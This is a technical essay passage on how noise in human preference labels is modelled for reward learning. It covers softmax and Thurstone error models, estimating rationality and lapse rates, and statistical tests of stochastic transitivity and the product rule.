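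It is also unclear why annotators' errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. The distribution arises as the limit for the largest of many random quantities, so it might suit an annotator who judges each response by its most striking feature. An annotator who adds up many small impressions would have roughly normal errors. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for Gumbel errors.

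### Thurstone's normal errors

Thurstone himself used normal errors. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of *σ*, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. He chose this form tentatively and suggested trying others. Yellott points out that if he had happened on the Gumbel distribution, which was little known at the time, he would in effect have discovered Luce's axiom.

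The table below compares the two models, with *σ* set so that they agree at a gap of 1.

| Reward gap | Better response chosen, Gumbel errors (*β* = 1) | Better response chosen, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The models differ most in the probability they assign to large mistakes. At a gap of 5, the annotator picks the worse response about once in 150 comparisons if the errors are Gumbel and about once in 1,000 if they are normal. A label that contradicts a confident score therefore has even more influence on a reward model fitted with normal errors than on one fitted with the Bradley–Terry model.

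A third model, a threshold model that Dawkins published in 1969, makes similar predictions for pairs. Each option has a threshold, and better options have lower ones. The person draws a random level of excitation and chooses the option whose threshold it passes. If it passes both, they choose at random, and if it passes neither, they draw again. If someone prefers A to B and B to C 80% of the time each, the softmax rule predicts that they will prefer A to C 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the threshold model and 95% for Thurstone's. According to Yellott, all three fitted Dawkins's large set of pairwise data very well.

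Choices among three options distinguish the threshold model more clearly from models of Thurstone's type. In the threshold model, the chance of choosing the worst option doesn't depend on how good the middle one is, which is impossible in any of the latter.

### Paying for information

Annotators may also make mistakes because avoiding them takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from default probabilities *p⁰* to better-informed ones. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probability, that unlikely outcomes cost more to single out, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply while their costs add, the cost has to be logarithmic, −(1/*β*) log *p*. Someone who weighs average reward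 against this cost maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_i^0}$$

and the solution is

$$p_i = \frac{p_i^0 \exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j p_j^0 \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

This is a prior-weighted softmax, and it reduces to the ordinary rule when the default probabilities are equal. *β* represents the resources available for the decision. A person with no resources chooses according to the default probabilities, and a person with unlimited resources always chooses the best option.

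Ortega and Braun argue that people's choices can fit this formula without people working out the best trade-off, which would be harder than simply finding the best option. In their account, people search at random until their resources run out, and an observer uses the formula to describe the result. Suppose someone draws *m* options from a large pool and keeps the best. The chance of ending up with a particular option is then proportional to its default probability times exp((*m* − 1) log *F*), where *F* is the share of the pool that is no better. More searching therefore acts like a higher *β*, as Ortega and Braun intend. But the exponent contains the logarithm of the option's percentile rank, so this account supports the softmax rule only if reward is measured on that logarithmic scale.

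Matějka and McKay derive the same formula from rational inattention. Their decision maker has uncertain beliefs about how good the options are and can ask any questions before choosing. Asking questions carries a penalty of *λ* times the expected fall in the entropy of those beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions asked. Distinguishing between cases that lead to the same choice adds to the penalty without improving the reward, so the best strategy produces at most one set of final beliefs for each option. The penalty then depends only on the choice probabilities, and maximising average reward minus the penalty gives the prior-weighted softmax with *β* = 1/*λ*.

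In this model, the default probabilities are part of the solution. Each is the probability of choosing that option, averaged over all the situations the person thinks possible. If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, the defaults are equal and the choice rule reduces to the ordinary softmax. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving *λ*, because people pay more attention when more is at stake.

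Of these derivations, rational inattention seems closest to what annotators do, since they have to decide how carefully to read. Its measure of effort fits less well, because it depends only on how much uncertainty the annotator removes. Checking a long proof therefore counts as no more effort than checking a spelling if the annotator was equally unsure about both, even though the proof takes longer to read.

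### How habits enter the labels

The prior term matters because we can infer only the sum *βr* + log *p⁰* from labels. Suppose an annotator's default is to pick the longer of two responses 60% of the time, *β* is 1, and the shorter response is better by 0.4. The annotator then chooses each about half the time, and a reward model that assumes the ordinary softmax gives them about equal rewards. If *β* were 0.5 with the same default, the annotator would choose the longer response 55% of the time, and the reward model would rank the worse response higher. The default acts like a reward bonus of ln(0.6/0.4)/*β* for the longer response, which is 0.41 when *β* is 1 and 0.81 when it is 0.5, so the same habit distorts the learned rewards more when annotators are less careful and *β* is lower.

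A preference for whichever response comes first has the same mathematical effect as a preference for longer responses. Developers can detect it by swapping the order, but they can't swap the lengths without rewriting the responses. Favoring longer responses may even be sensible if they have usually been better in the past, but the habit still isn't evidence about the response in front of the annotator.

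Information-cost models also differ from the ordinary softmax on near-duplicates. Pitis imagines choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Under the ordinary softmax, a person picks one of the paraphrases 91% of the time and the distinct response 9% of the time. In Matějka and McKay's model, someone who knows that the paraphrases are equally good treats them as a single option. If they have no reason to favour either answer, they choose the distinct response half the time.

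Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make an existing one *more* likely to be chosen, which can't happen in any random utility model. Ortega and Braun expect the prior, and possibly *β*, to change with the choice set. Information costs therefore don't guarantee IIA when the chooser's prior treats the options differently.

### Other entropies give other rules

In the additive perturbed utility model of Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), people choose their probabilities directly. As Pitis describes it, they maximise

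$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \sum_i c(p_i)$$

where *c* is a cost that makes it expensive to concentrate on one option. Many cost functions are possible, but IIA singles out *c(p)* = (1/*β*) *p* log *p*, which gives Shannon entropy and the softmax rule. A higher *β* means that concentrating on the best option costs less.

If the cost is instead proportional to the squared probability, the result is the same straight-line probabilities that come from minimising the sum of squares. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the cost set so that the average reward is 1.575, the odds of the best option over the worst are 13.5 to 1. Removing the middle option lowers those odds to 3.7 to 1. Under the softmax rule, the odds are 7.4 to 1 with or without the middle option. Pitis tested a family of entropies that includes the entropies behind both rules, fixing the rewards of two options and drawing the others at random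 500 times. The log odds between the two fixed options stayed constant only for Shannon entropy.

The choice of entropy is therefore an assumption about behaviour. *Beyond the logit model* (Galichon, 2026) shows that every random utility model has its own generalised entropy. Gumbel errors correspond to Shannon entropy, while normal errors correspond to a different one. Maximising that other entropy gives Thurstone's model. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) also shows that, for a given prior, rational inattention can reproduce any additive random utility model with a suitable measure of information cost.

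### Does agreement among the derivations count as evidence?

| Derivation | Main premise | What *β* measures |
|---|---|---|
| Luce | Odds don't depend on the choice set | Nothing separate from reward |
| Pitis | Odds depend only on the reward gap | Log odds per unit of reward |
| Random utility | Errors are independent and Gumbel | How small the errors are |
| Ortega and Braun | Information costs add up across steps | Resources for the decision |
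| Matějka and McKay | Attention has a cost, measured by Shannon entropy | How cheap information is |
| Perturbed utility | Concentrating probability has a cost, and IIA holds | How cheap concentrating is |

Pitis argues that this agreement is evidence of the softmax rule's "structural importance". That is a fair claim about the mathematics, but the agreement is much weaker evidence that annotators follow the rule, because the derivations aren't independent of each other.

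Some of these derivations start from equivalent assumptions. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) draws on earlier proofs that IIA, a constant cost of reducing Shannon entropy and the Gumbel-error model all describe the same choice probabilities. Labels that violate one of them therefore violate all three.

The information-cost derivations start from different assumptions but rely on closely related mathematics. Ortega and Braun assume that costs add when probabilities multiply, which gives a logarithm. Pitis assumes that odds multiply when reward gaps add, which gives an exponential. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither paper tests whether people's effort or odds behave that way.

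Steverson and colleagues also show that the agreement fails as soon as the cost of reducing mistakes varies with the choice set, which amounts to giving each set its own *β*. Choices within any one set still follow the softmax rule, but the odds between two responses can change when a third appears. One example is the satisficing annotator whose average shortfall stays the same in every choice set.

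A single pair can't test IIA, because IIA concerns the odds between two responses across different choice sets. Pairwise labels, however many, test it only indirectly. If IIA also held for sets of three, the odds of A over C would have to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Pairwise labels can violate this product rule even when each pair looks reasonable on its own.

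## Measuring how noisy an annotator is

The product rule holds at every value of *β*, so researchers can check labels against it without knowing how noisy the annotator is. Estimating *β* is harder because an annotator's choices depend only on *β* multiplied by the reward gap.

### What β can and cannot mean

If we double rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 and halve *β* from 1 to 0.5, the choice probabilities stay at 67%, 24% and 9%. We can't distinguish these two descriptions, however many labels we collect, so an annotator's *β* of 2 has no meaning until we fix the unit of reward. Even Pitis's axioms, which make differences in reward meaningful, leave the unit arbitrary.

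Ratios of *β* are meaningful without a unit, provided the annotators share the same rewards. If one annotator picks the better response of a pair 73% of the time and another picks it 88%, the second has twice the log odds and therefore twice the *β*.

When developers fix *β* at 1, the noise affects the size of the learned rewards instead. A reward model trained on careful labels gives the same responses more widely separated rewards than one trained on careless labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. They rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation, which removed this information about the noise.

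*β* can also be set by targeting an accuracy. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes *β* until about 95% of simulated answers agree with the reward. The resulting *β* depends on the pairs as much as on the simulated person. An accuracy of 95% requires a *β* of 2.94 if the two options in every pair differ in reward by 1, and 5.89 if they differ by 0.5.

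### Estimating β when the rewards are known

If a researcher knows the rewards, *β* is the only unknown and maximum likelihood can estimate it. Let *Δ_k* be the reward gap in pair *k*, and let *c_k* be 1 if the annotator chose the better response and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting *β* satisfies

$$\sum_k \Delta_k\, c_k = \sum_k \Delta_k\, \sigma(\beta \Delta_k)$$

The left side is the reward the annotator gained over always choosing the worse response, and the right side is the expected gain under the model. This is the maximum-entropy constraint again, with a measured average in place of an assumed one. For example, an annotator who gets 80 of 100 pairs right at a gap of 1 has a *β* of ln 4, or 1.39. At *β* = 1 with gaps of 1, an estimate of *β* from 20 labels has a standard error of about 0.5, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 500 labels. If an annotator makes no mistakes, *β* has no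 finite estimate.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) told people how many points each colour of tile on a grid was worth, so the rewards were known. They studied three types of feedback: demonstrations, in which a person steers through the grid; comparisons between two paths; and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. For each type, they fitted *β* to 20 pieces of feedback on four known rewards, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They measured the result by regret, which is 0 if a robot that follows the inferred reward does as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than chance.

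They first simulated people who followed the softmax rule. The fitted *β* was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and it led to about the same regret as the true *β*. Assuming *β* = 1 did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than *β* = 1 implies, but did little harm when the person was more accurate.

Overestimating *β* is worse than underestimating it because it gives mistakes too much influence. Suppose A is better than B by 1, the only other hypothesis is that B is better by 1, and the annotator picks B by mistake. This label multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by 2.7 if *β* is assumed to be 1, and by 148 if it is assumed to be 5. Underestimating *β* makes the robot less confident, but if the person never errs, the true reward still fits the feedback as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

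This advice applies less to ordinary reward models. All the candidate rewards in the experiment had the same overall size, but a reward model can learn its own scale, so a wrong constant *β* mainly stretches or shrinks the learned rewards and leaves their order unchanged. The value of *β* matters more when something else fixes the scale, or when a developer combines types of feedback with different amounts of noise.

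Fitting *β* also helped with some simulated people who didn't follow the softmax rule. An appendix to the paper's 2022 preprint simulated people who both undervalued later rewards and fixated on the most intense ones. Regret was 0.37 with *β* fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted *β* and 0.05 with a perfect model of both biases. But fitting *β* did not help when the simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen next, and more noise poorly describes someone who errs in a consistent direction.

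The study of real people had only seven participants, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. They gave the demonstrations under time pressure, with controls that kept sliding the agent in its last direction. Fitting *β* improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (*p* = 0.02) and helped most when the robot chose which type of feedback to ask for (*p* = 0.0001). If these tests counted each participant's five trials as independent, the results are less certain than the *p*-values suggest. For comparisons, the type of feedback closest to preference labels, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.34), because participants made few mistakes. They had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour, which made the task much easier than judging two essays.

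### Random lapses

Annotators also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the reward gap, such as clicking the wrong button or not reading the responses. The lapse rate *α* is the share of judgments they make at random. Half of those happen to be right, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\beta\,(r_A - r_B))$$

With *α* = 0.1, an annotator has at most a 95% chance of choosing the better response, however large the gap. A low *β* also causes mistakes, but they disappear as the gap grows. The last column below uses a *β* of 0.885, which gives the same chance of choosing the better response at a gap of 1 as the annotator with lapses has.

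| Reward gap | *β* = 1, no lapses | *β* = 1, 10% lapses | *β* = 0.885, no lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 95.0% | >99.9% |

At a gap of 2, hundreds of labels would not be enough to reliably tell the last two columns apart. At a gap of 5, the annotator with lapses makes almost five times as many mistakes. Researchers can therefore estimate lapses by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as a good response paired with gibberish. An annotator who picks the gibberish 5% of the time has a lapse rate of about 10%.

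In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed a lapse rate of 10%, reasoning that people have a constant chance of error that doesn't vanish when one clip is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues did not explain the 10% figure, and fits the rate to data instead. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per choice, so there is little reason to expect the same rate from people reading long responses. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, flips some answers after the teacher has chosen. Flipping 5% of answers is equivalent to a 10% lapse rate.

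Allowing for lapses also limits how much a single bad label can add to the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 adds 10. With *α* = 0.1, no label can add more than ln 20, or about 3.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Using a fixed *β* and lapse rate still assumes that annotators find every pair equally easy to read. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. For example, a fluent answer may contain a serious error that is easy to miss. If two responses differ by 0.2 and *β* is 1, the annotator picks the better one 55% of the time. The annotator does the same if they differ by 2 but *β* is only 0.1. A reward model trained with *β* = 1 learns a gap of 0.2 in both cases, so it penalizes the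 serious error only slightly.

More labels of the same kind don't solve this, because they only measure the 55% more precisely. Xing shows that the number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows with 1/(*β*²*Δ*²), so halving *β* roughly quadruples it.

In a dataset of perceptual comparisons that Xing analysed, the steepness of the curve relating the gap between two options to people's choices varied sixfold between individuals, which is some evidence that noise varies from person to person. Judging text is a different task, but noise seems likely to vary with effort there too. The researchers who compared summaries came close to full agreement after discussion, so unless they were mostly conforming, many of the differences between the summaries had been hard to notice rather than small.

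Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate *β* for every label. A model judge estimates the probability *D* that the label reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring, and *β* falls as *D* rises:

$$\beta = \sigma(k(\theta - D))$$

Here *θ* is a threshold and *k* sets how sharply *β* drops around it. In the larger of two experiments, each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the simulated labels favoured the wrong answer three times out of four. A language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before training, 67.6% after training with the variable *β*, and about 1.7% after training with a fixed *β*.

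This is a large improvement, but *β* here depends on which response the annotator chose, so it doesn't measure how noisy the annotator is or give valid probabilities. Suppose A is better by 1, and *β* is 0.9 if the annotator picks A and 0.1 if they pick B. The formula gives A a probability of 71% and B a probability of 47.5%, which add up to more than 100%. The method is better understood as trusting some labels less than others, using information from the model judge about which ones. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed *β*. For the four types it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

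### Signs of how strong a preference is

Instead of estimating *β*, a developer can look for direct evidence of the reward gap. People often choose faster when they have a strong preference, but they also differ in reading speed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within a group, such as the labels from one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. The ranking loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, with reward gaps in place of rewards. The method assumes no particular formula linking response time to preference strength, and it also works with other signals of strength.

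In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. To test it on real labels, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses, and scored the reward models on a separate benchmark. Using agreement among the four annotators as the signal raised the score by 3.0 points. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not significant. Response time worked poorly, but the annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which may have obscured how long they took to decide.

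Agreement has two disadvantages as a signal. It requires several labels per pair, and under the softmax rule it depends on *β* times the gap, just as the choices do. For example, if four annotators all miss the same subtle error, they will split evenly, and the method will treat the pair as close. Repeat agreement has the same limitation.

The loss can also include how strongly annotators say they prefer a response. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. The reward model is then trained with a target of 0.75 instead of 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10, at *β* = 1. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team instead collected four levels of strength, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

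The method assumes that annotators' ratings match the population's preferences on average, but annotators may not be able to judge those preferences. If only 60% of people prefer the response that annotators call slightly better in a pair, the correct reward gap is 0.41, and the reward model learns one almost three times as large. A developer could check the assumption by showing a sample of those pairs to more people.

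*SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model's rating of how strong each preference is to set *β* between 0.03 and 0.3 for each pair. This *β* is the penalty weight in direct preference optimisation, not an estimate of anyone's rationality.

### When a variable β is still testable

Letting *β* vary makes the softmax rule more realistic but can leave it without testable predictions. Suppose one annotator judges all ten pairs of five responses many times. This gives ten log odds to explain, but the five rewards have only four independent gaps between them.

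| How *β* varies | Numbers to fit | Exact checks left |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every pair | 4 | 6 |
| Depends on one measured feature, such as length | 5 | 5 |
| Free for every pair | 13 | 0 |

In the last row, a modeller can choose almost any gaps and adjust each *β* to match. The only remaining prediction is that the annotator's majority choices won't form a cycle, because a positive *β* can't make the worse response win more often. If each pair can also have its own default towards one response, cycles become possible too. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, no fitting method can separate reward, attention and defaults using labels alone.

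A separate *β* for each annotator is much less of a problem, as long as the modeller doesn't pool their labels. If one annotator has twice the *β* of another, the first's log odds must be twice the second's on every pair. For example, on a pair where the first picks the better response 95% of the time, the second must pick it 81% of the time.

The modeller can also use a feature of the pair, such as length or time limits, as long as they choose it in advance and measure it without looking at the choices. A difficulty score computed from the same labels doesn't qualify, because it would explain any pattern after the fact.

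A researcher could learn more than they would from ordinary labels by showing annotators the same pair again with more time or with fact-checking tools. If annotators then pick the better response 88% of the time instead of 55%, the difference between the responses was probably hard to see, and if they stay near 55%, it was probably small. This assumes that the extra help changed how well annotators could see the difference but not what they value. A tool that flagged one response as wrong would violate that assumption, because annotators might follow the flag without checking it.

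## Transitivity tests

The softmax rule requires pairwise choices among three responses to obey the product rule exactly. Looser versions of this requirement are called stochastic transitivity. An annotator can fail the exact version and still pass a looser one, so interpreting a test result requires knowing which version was tested.

### Four conditions on three responses

Suppose an annotator chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The conditions below differ in how often the annotator must then choose A over C.

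| Condition | Requirement for A over C | If A over B is 60% and B over C is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two figures | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two figures | At least 80% |
| Product rule | Odds equal the other two odds multiplied together | Exactly 85.7% |

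Each condition implies every condition above it. For example, the product rule implies strong transitivity because the product of two odds that are each at least 1 is at least as large as either of them.

An annotator's choices can satisfy strong transitivity without following the softmax rule. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 80%. Strong transitivity holds because the last figure is the largest. But the product rule requires about 88% for A over C, since the odds of 2.7 to 1 for each of the first two pairs multiply to 7.3 to 1. A different curve relating reward gaps to choice probabilities, one that rises from 73% at a gap of 1 to only 80% at a gap of 2, would fit these choices.

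*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) places models with a single curve for all pairs, such as Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's, just below strong transitivity in generality. Four responses are enough to check for a single curve without assuming its shape. If *r_A* − *r_B* is at least as large as *r_C* − *r_D*, then adding *r_B* − *r_C* to both sides shows that *r_A* − *r_C* is at least as large as *r_B* − *r_D*. Under a single curve, an annotator who picks A over B at least as reliably as C over D must therefore pick A over C at least as reliably as B over D.

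Moderate and weak transitivity correspond to letting *β* vary from pair to pair. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, prove that choices are moderately transitive exactly when some rising curve *F* gives

$$P(A \succ B) = F\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

where *d(A, B)* measures how different the two responses are. It has to behave like a distance, so that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. Dividing by a large *d* has the same effect as a low *β*, which makes very different responses hard to compare. If *d* can take any positive values, without the rule about detours, the only condition left is weak transitivity. (He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter form of moderate transitivity than the one in the table, but no finite set of choices could tell the two apart.)

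A common reason people violate strong transitivity is that some pairs of options are easier to compare than others. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape but only 67% against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong transitivity would require at least 85% in both cases. Something similar could happen with text, since an annotator can easily spot a mistake when comparing two drafts that differ in one paragraph but may struggle to compare the better draft with a response in another format.

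He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, which concluded that weak and moderate transitivity often hold and that strong transitivity frequently fails. Moderate transitivity is still demanding when there are many responses. With three responses, it allows two thirds of the highest-to-lowest orderings of the choice probabilities that weak transitivity allows. With four it allows under a quarter, and with five under one in 17.

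### Why a single cycle refutes nothing

Suppose an annotator judges each pair of responses A, B and C once, and picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking agrees with all three choices, but someone who follows the softmax rule exactly will still sometimes produce such a cycle. If the responses are equally good and the judgments are independent, each of the eight possible sets of answers has a probability of 1/8. Two of the eight are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

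Cycles become rarer as the gaps between rewards grow. If A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and *β* is 1, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2. The annotator picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 0.064. The opposite cycle has probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, which is also 0.064, so the total probability of a cycle is about 0.127.

Under the softmax rule, the two directions are equally likely whatever the rewards. Each response wins exactly once in either cycle, so both have the probability

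$$\frac{e^{\beta r_A}\, e^{\beta r_B}\, e^{\beta r_C}}{(e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B})(e^{\beta r_B}+e^{\beta r_C})(e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_C})}$$

Conversely, if the two cycles are equally likely, the product rule holds. Dividing the probability of the first cycle by that of the second gives the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, divided by the odds of A over C. If this ratio is 1, the odds of A over C equal the product of the other two odds, which is the product rule. For the annotator with figures of 73%, 73% and 80%, the first cycle has a probability of 10.7% and the second 5.8%.

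### Counting cycles

One test takes the Bradley–Terry model as its null hypothesis and compares the number of cycles in the labels with the number the model would produce. A researcher fits the rewards, then repeatedly simulates a new answer to every comparison and counts the cycles. The researcher rejects the model if the real count falls outside the range of nearly all the simulated counts. One judgment per pair is enough, provided that annotators have judged all three pairs in many sets of three responses.

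Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, looked for cycles in the choices eight language models made between films. Depending on the language model, 3.8% to 12.7% of the sets of three films contained a cycle, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry models and 25% for coin-flipping. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is a conservative approximation.

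The result may have more to do with how they collected the choices. They set the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, to 0. When they repeated a question, the answers matched the model's usual answer 95.9% to 100% of the time on average. The simulations instead drew a fresh random answer for every comparison. A chooser with a fixed ranking and no noise would never produce a cycle, so it would fail this test for having too few, which counts against the softmax rule as a description of noise just as much as having too many.

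The total number of cycles is also an insensitive measure. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the annotator with figures of 73%, 73% and 80% gives 69%, 69% and 84%. The fitted model predicts a cycle in 15.7% of sets of three judgments, and the annotator produces one in 16.5%. It would take nearly 9,000 sets for that difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing how many cycles go in each direction takes only about 280 sets, because 65% of this annotator's cycles go the same way. To compare directions, a researcher needs repeated judgments of the same three responses, or a rule fixed in advance for which response counts as A.

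An imbalance between the two directions refutes the product rule, but it doesn't show that the annotator has cyclic preferences. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B and B above C, but who chooses wrongly 10% of the time on each of those pairs and 30% of the time on A against C. One cycle then appears 24.3% of the time and the other 0.7%.

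### Testing the product rule directly

With repeated judgments of the same three pairs, a researcher can test the product rule without counting cycles. The null hypothesis is that the rule holds, and the statistic is

$$D = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} - \log\frac{p_{AC}}{p_{CA}}$$

where *p_AB* is the share of judgments in which the annotator chose A over B. Under the softmax rule, *D* is zero apart from sampling error. With *n* independent judgments of each pair, its standard error is roughly

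$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_{AB}\,p_{BA}} + \frac{1}{p_{BC}\,p_{CB}} + \frac{1}{p_{AC}\,p_{CA}}\right)}$$

For shares of 73%, 73% and 80%, *D* is 0.60. A test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting this with about 350 judgments per pair, or just over 1,000 in total. The approximation fails if an annotator never makes a mistake on one of the pairs, because the log odds are then infinite.

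*D* also measures how far the choices are from violating the looser conditions. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) split a set of preferences into a linear part, which fits some assignment of rewards, and a cyclic part, which runs around the triangle. When this split is applied to log odds, the cyclic part for three responses is one third of *D*. The table adds cyclic parts of different sizes to a linear part with a gap of 1 between neighbouring responses.

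| Cyclic part | A over B, and B over C | A over C | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | Product rule |
| 0.25 | 78% | 85% | Strong transitivity |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% | Strong transitivity, only just |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | Weak transitivity |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | Weak transitivity, only just |
| 3 | 98% | 27% | None |

Because the two steps are equal here, moderate and strong transitivity are the same condition. Strong transitivity does not fail until the cyclic part reaches half the linear step, and weak transitivity does not fail until it reaches twice the linear step. A test of either condition can therefore miss a sizeable departure from the softmax rule.

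*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test for more than three responses that covers all the pairs at once. It is designed for comparisons that record how much better one item is, such as a margin of victory or a graded rating. The null hypothesis is that every average margin is the difference between the two items' scores, so the margins add up to zero around any triangle. Suppose annotators rate A better than B by 1 point on average, B better than C by 1 and A better than C by 1.2. The best-fitting scores put A 0.73 above B and B 0.73 above C, which leaves a residual of size 0.27 on every pair.

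The statistic is the sum of the squared residuals, each multiplied by the number of comparisons of that pair. With 100 comparisons per pair, it is 21.3 here. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, dividing by the variance gives 5.3, which exceeds the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84. In Singh and Davidov's simulations, the test was substantially more powerful than one based on a statistic that Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940.

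If the test uses log odds instead of margins, its null hypothesis becomes the product rule, but the researcher has to allow for log odds being less precise for lopsided pairs. The test has no power if the comparisons contain no closed loops. For example, if annotators compare every response only with a single baseline, every possible result fits some set of rewards perfectly. Pairs with far more comparisons than the rest dominate the statistic, so the test can miss violations among rarely compared responses.

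### Telling logistic noise from normal noise

Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors, also violates the product rule, but only slightly. If A is preferred to B 73.1% of the time, and B to C equally often, the model predicts that A is preferred to C 89.1% of the time, while the product rule gives 88.1%. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 4,000 judgments of A against C for this difference to reach two standard errors, and about 7,700 for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. In practice we have to estimate all three rates, so the same 80% chance requires about 15,000 judgments per pair.

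Pairs with wider gaps are more informative. If annotators choose the better response 88.1% of the time on each step, the softmax rule gives 98.2% for A over C and normal errors give 99.1%. About 1,500 judgments per pair are enough to tell the two apart. But random lapses can easily cancel this advantage. An annotator with normal errors and a 2% lapse rate would choose the better response 87.3% of the time on each step and 98.1% of the time for A over C. The product rule gives 97.9% for A over C in this case, so the labels would look almost exactly logistic.

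A dataset with a few hundred judgments per pair therefore can't show that people's errors are logistic rather than normal. It can rule out larger departures, such as the annotator's 80% instead of 88%.

### Confirming weak transitivity

The usual null hypothesis is that transitivity holds. A study with too few judgments will generally fail to reject it, which can look like support for transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting it is evidence that the responses have a consistent ranking.

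The statistic, *T*, measures how far the observed shares are from a pattern that would break weak transitivity. Moving an observed share *p* to 50% lowers the fit to the labels by

$$2n\left[\,p\log(2p) + (1-p)\log(2(1-p))\,\right]$$

where *n* is the number of judgments of that pair. For each set of three responses, the researcher works out the cheapest way to turn the shares into a cycle in either direction. *T* is the smallest of these costs over all the sets.

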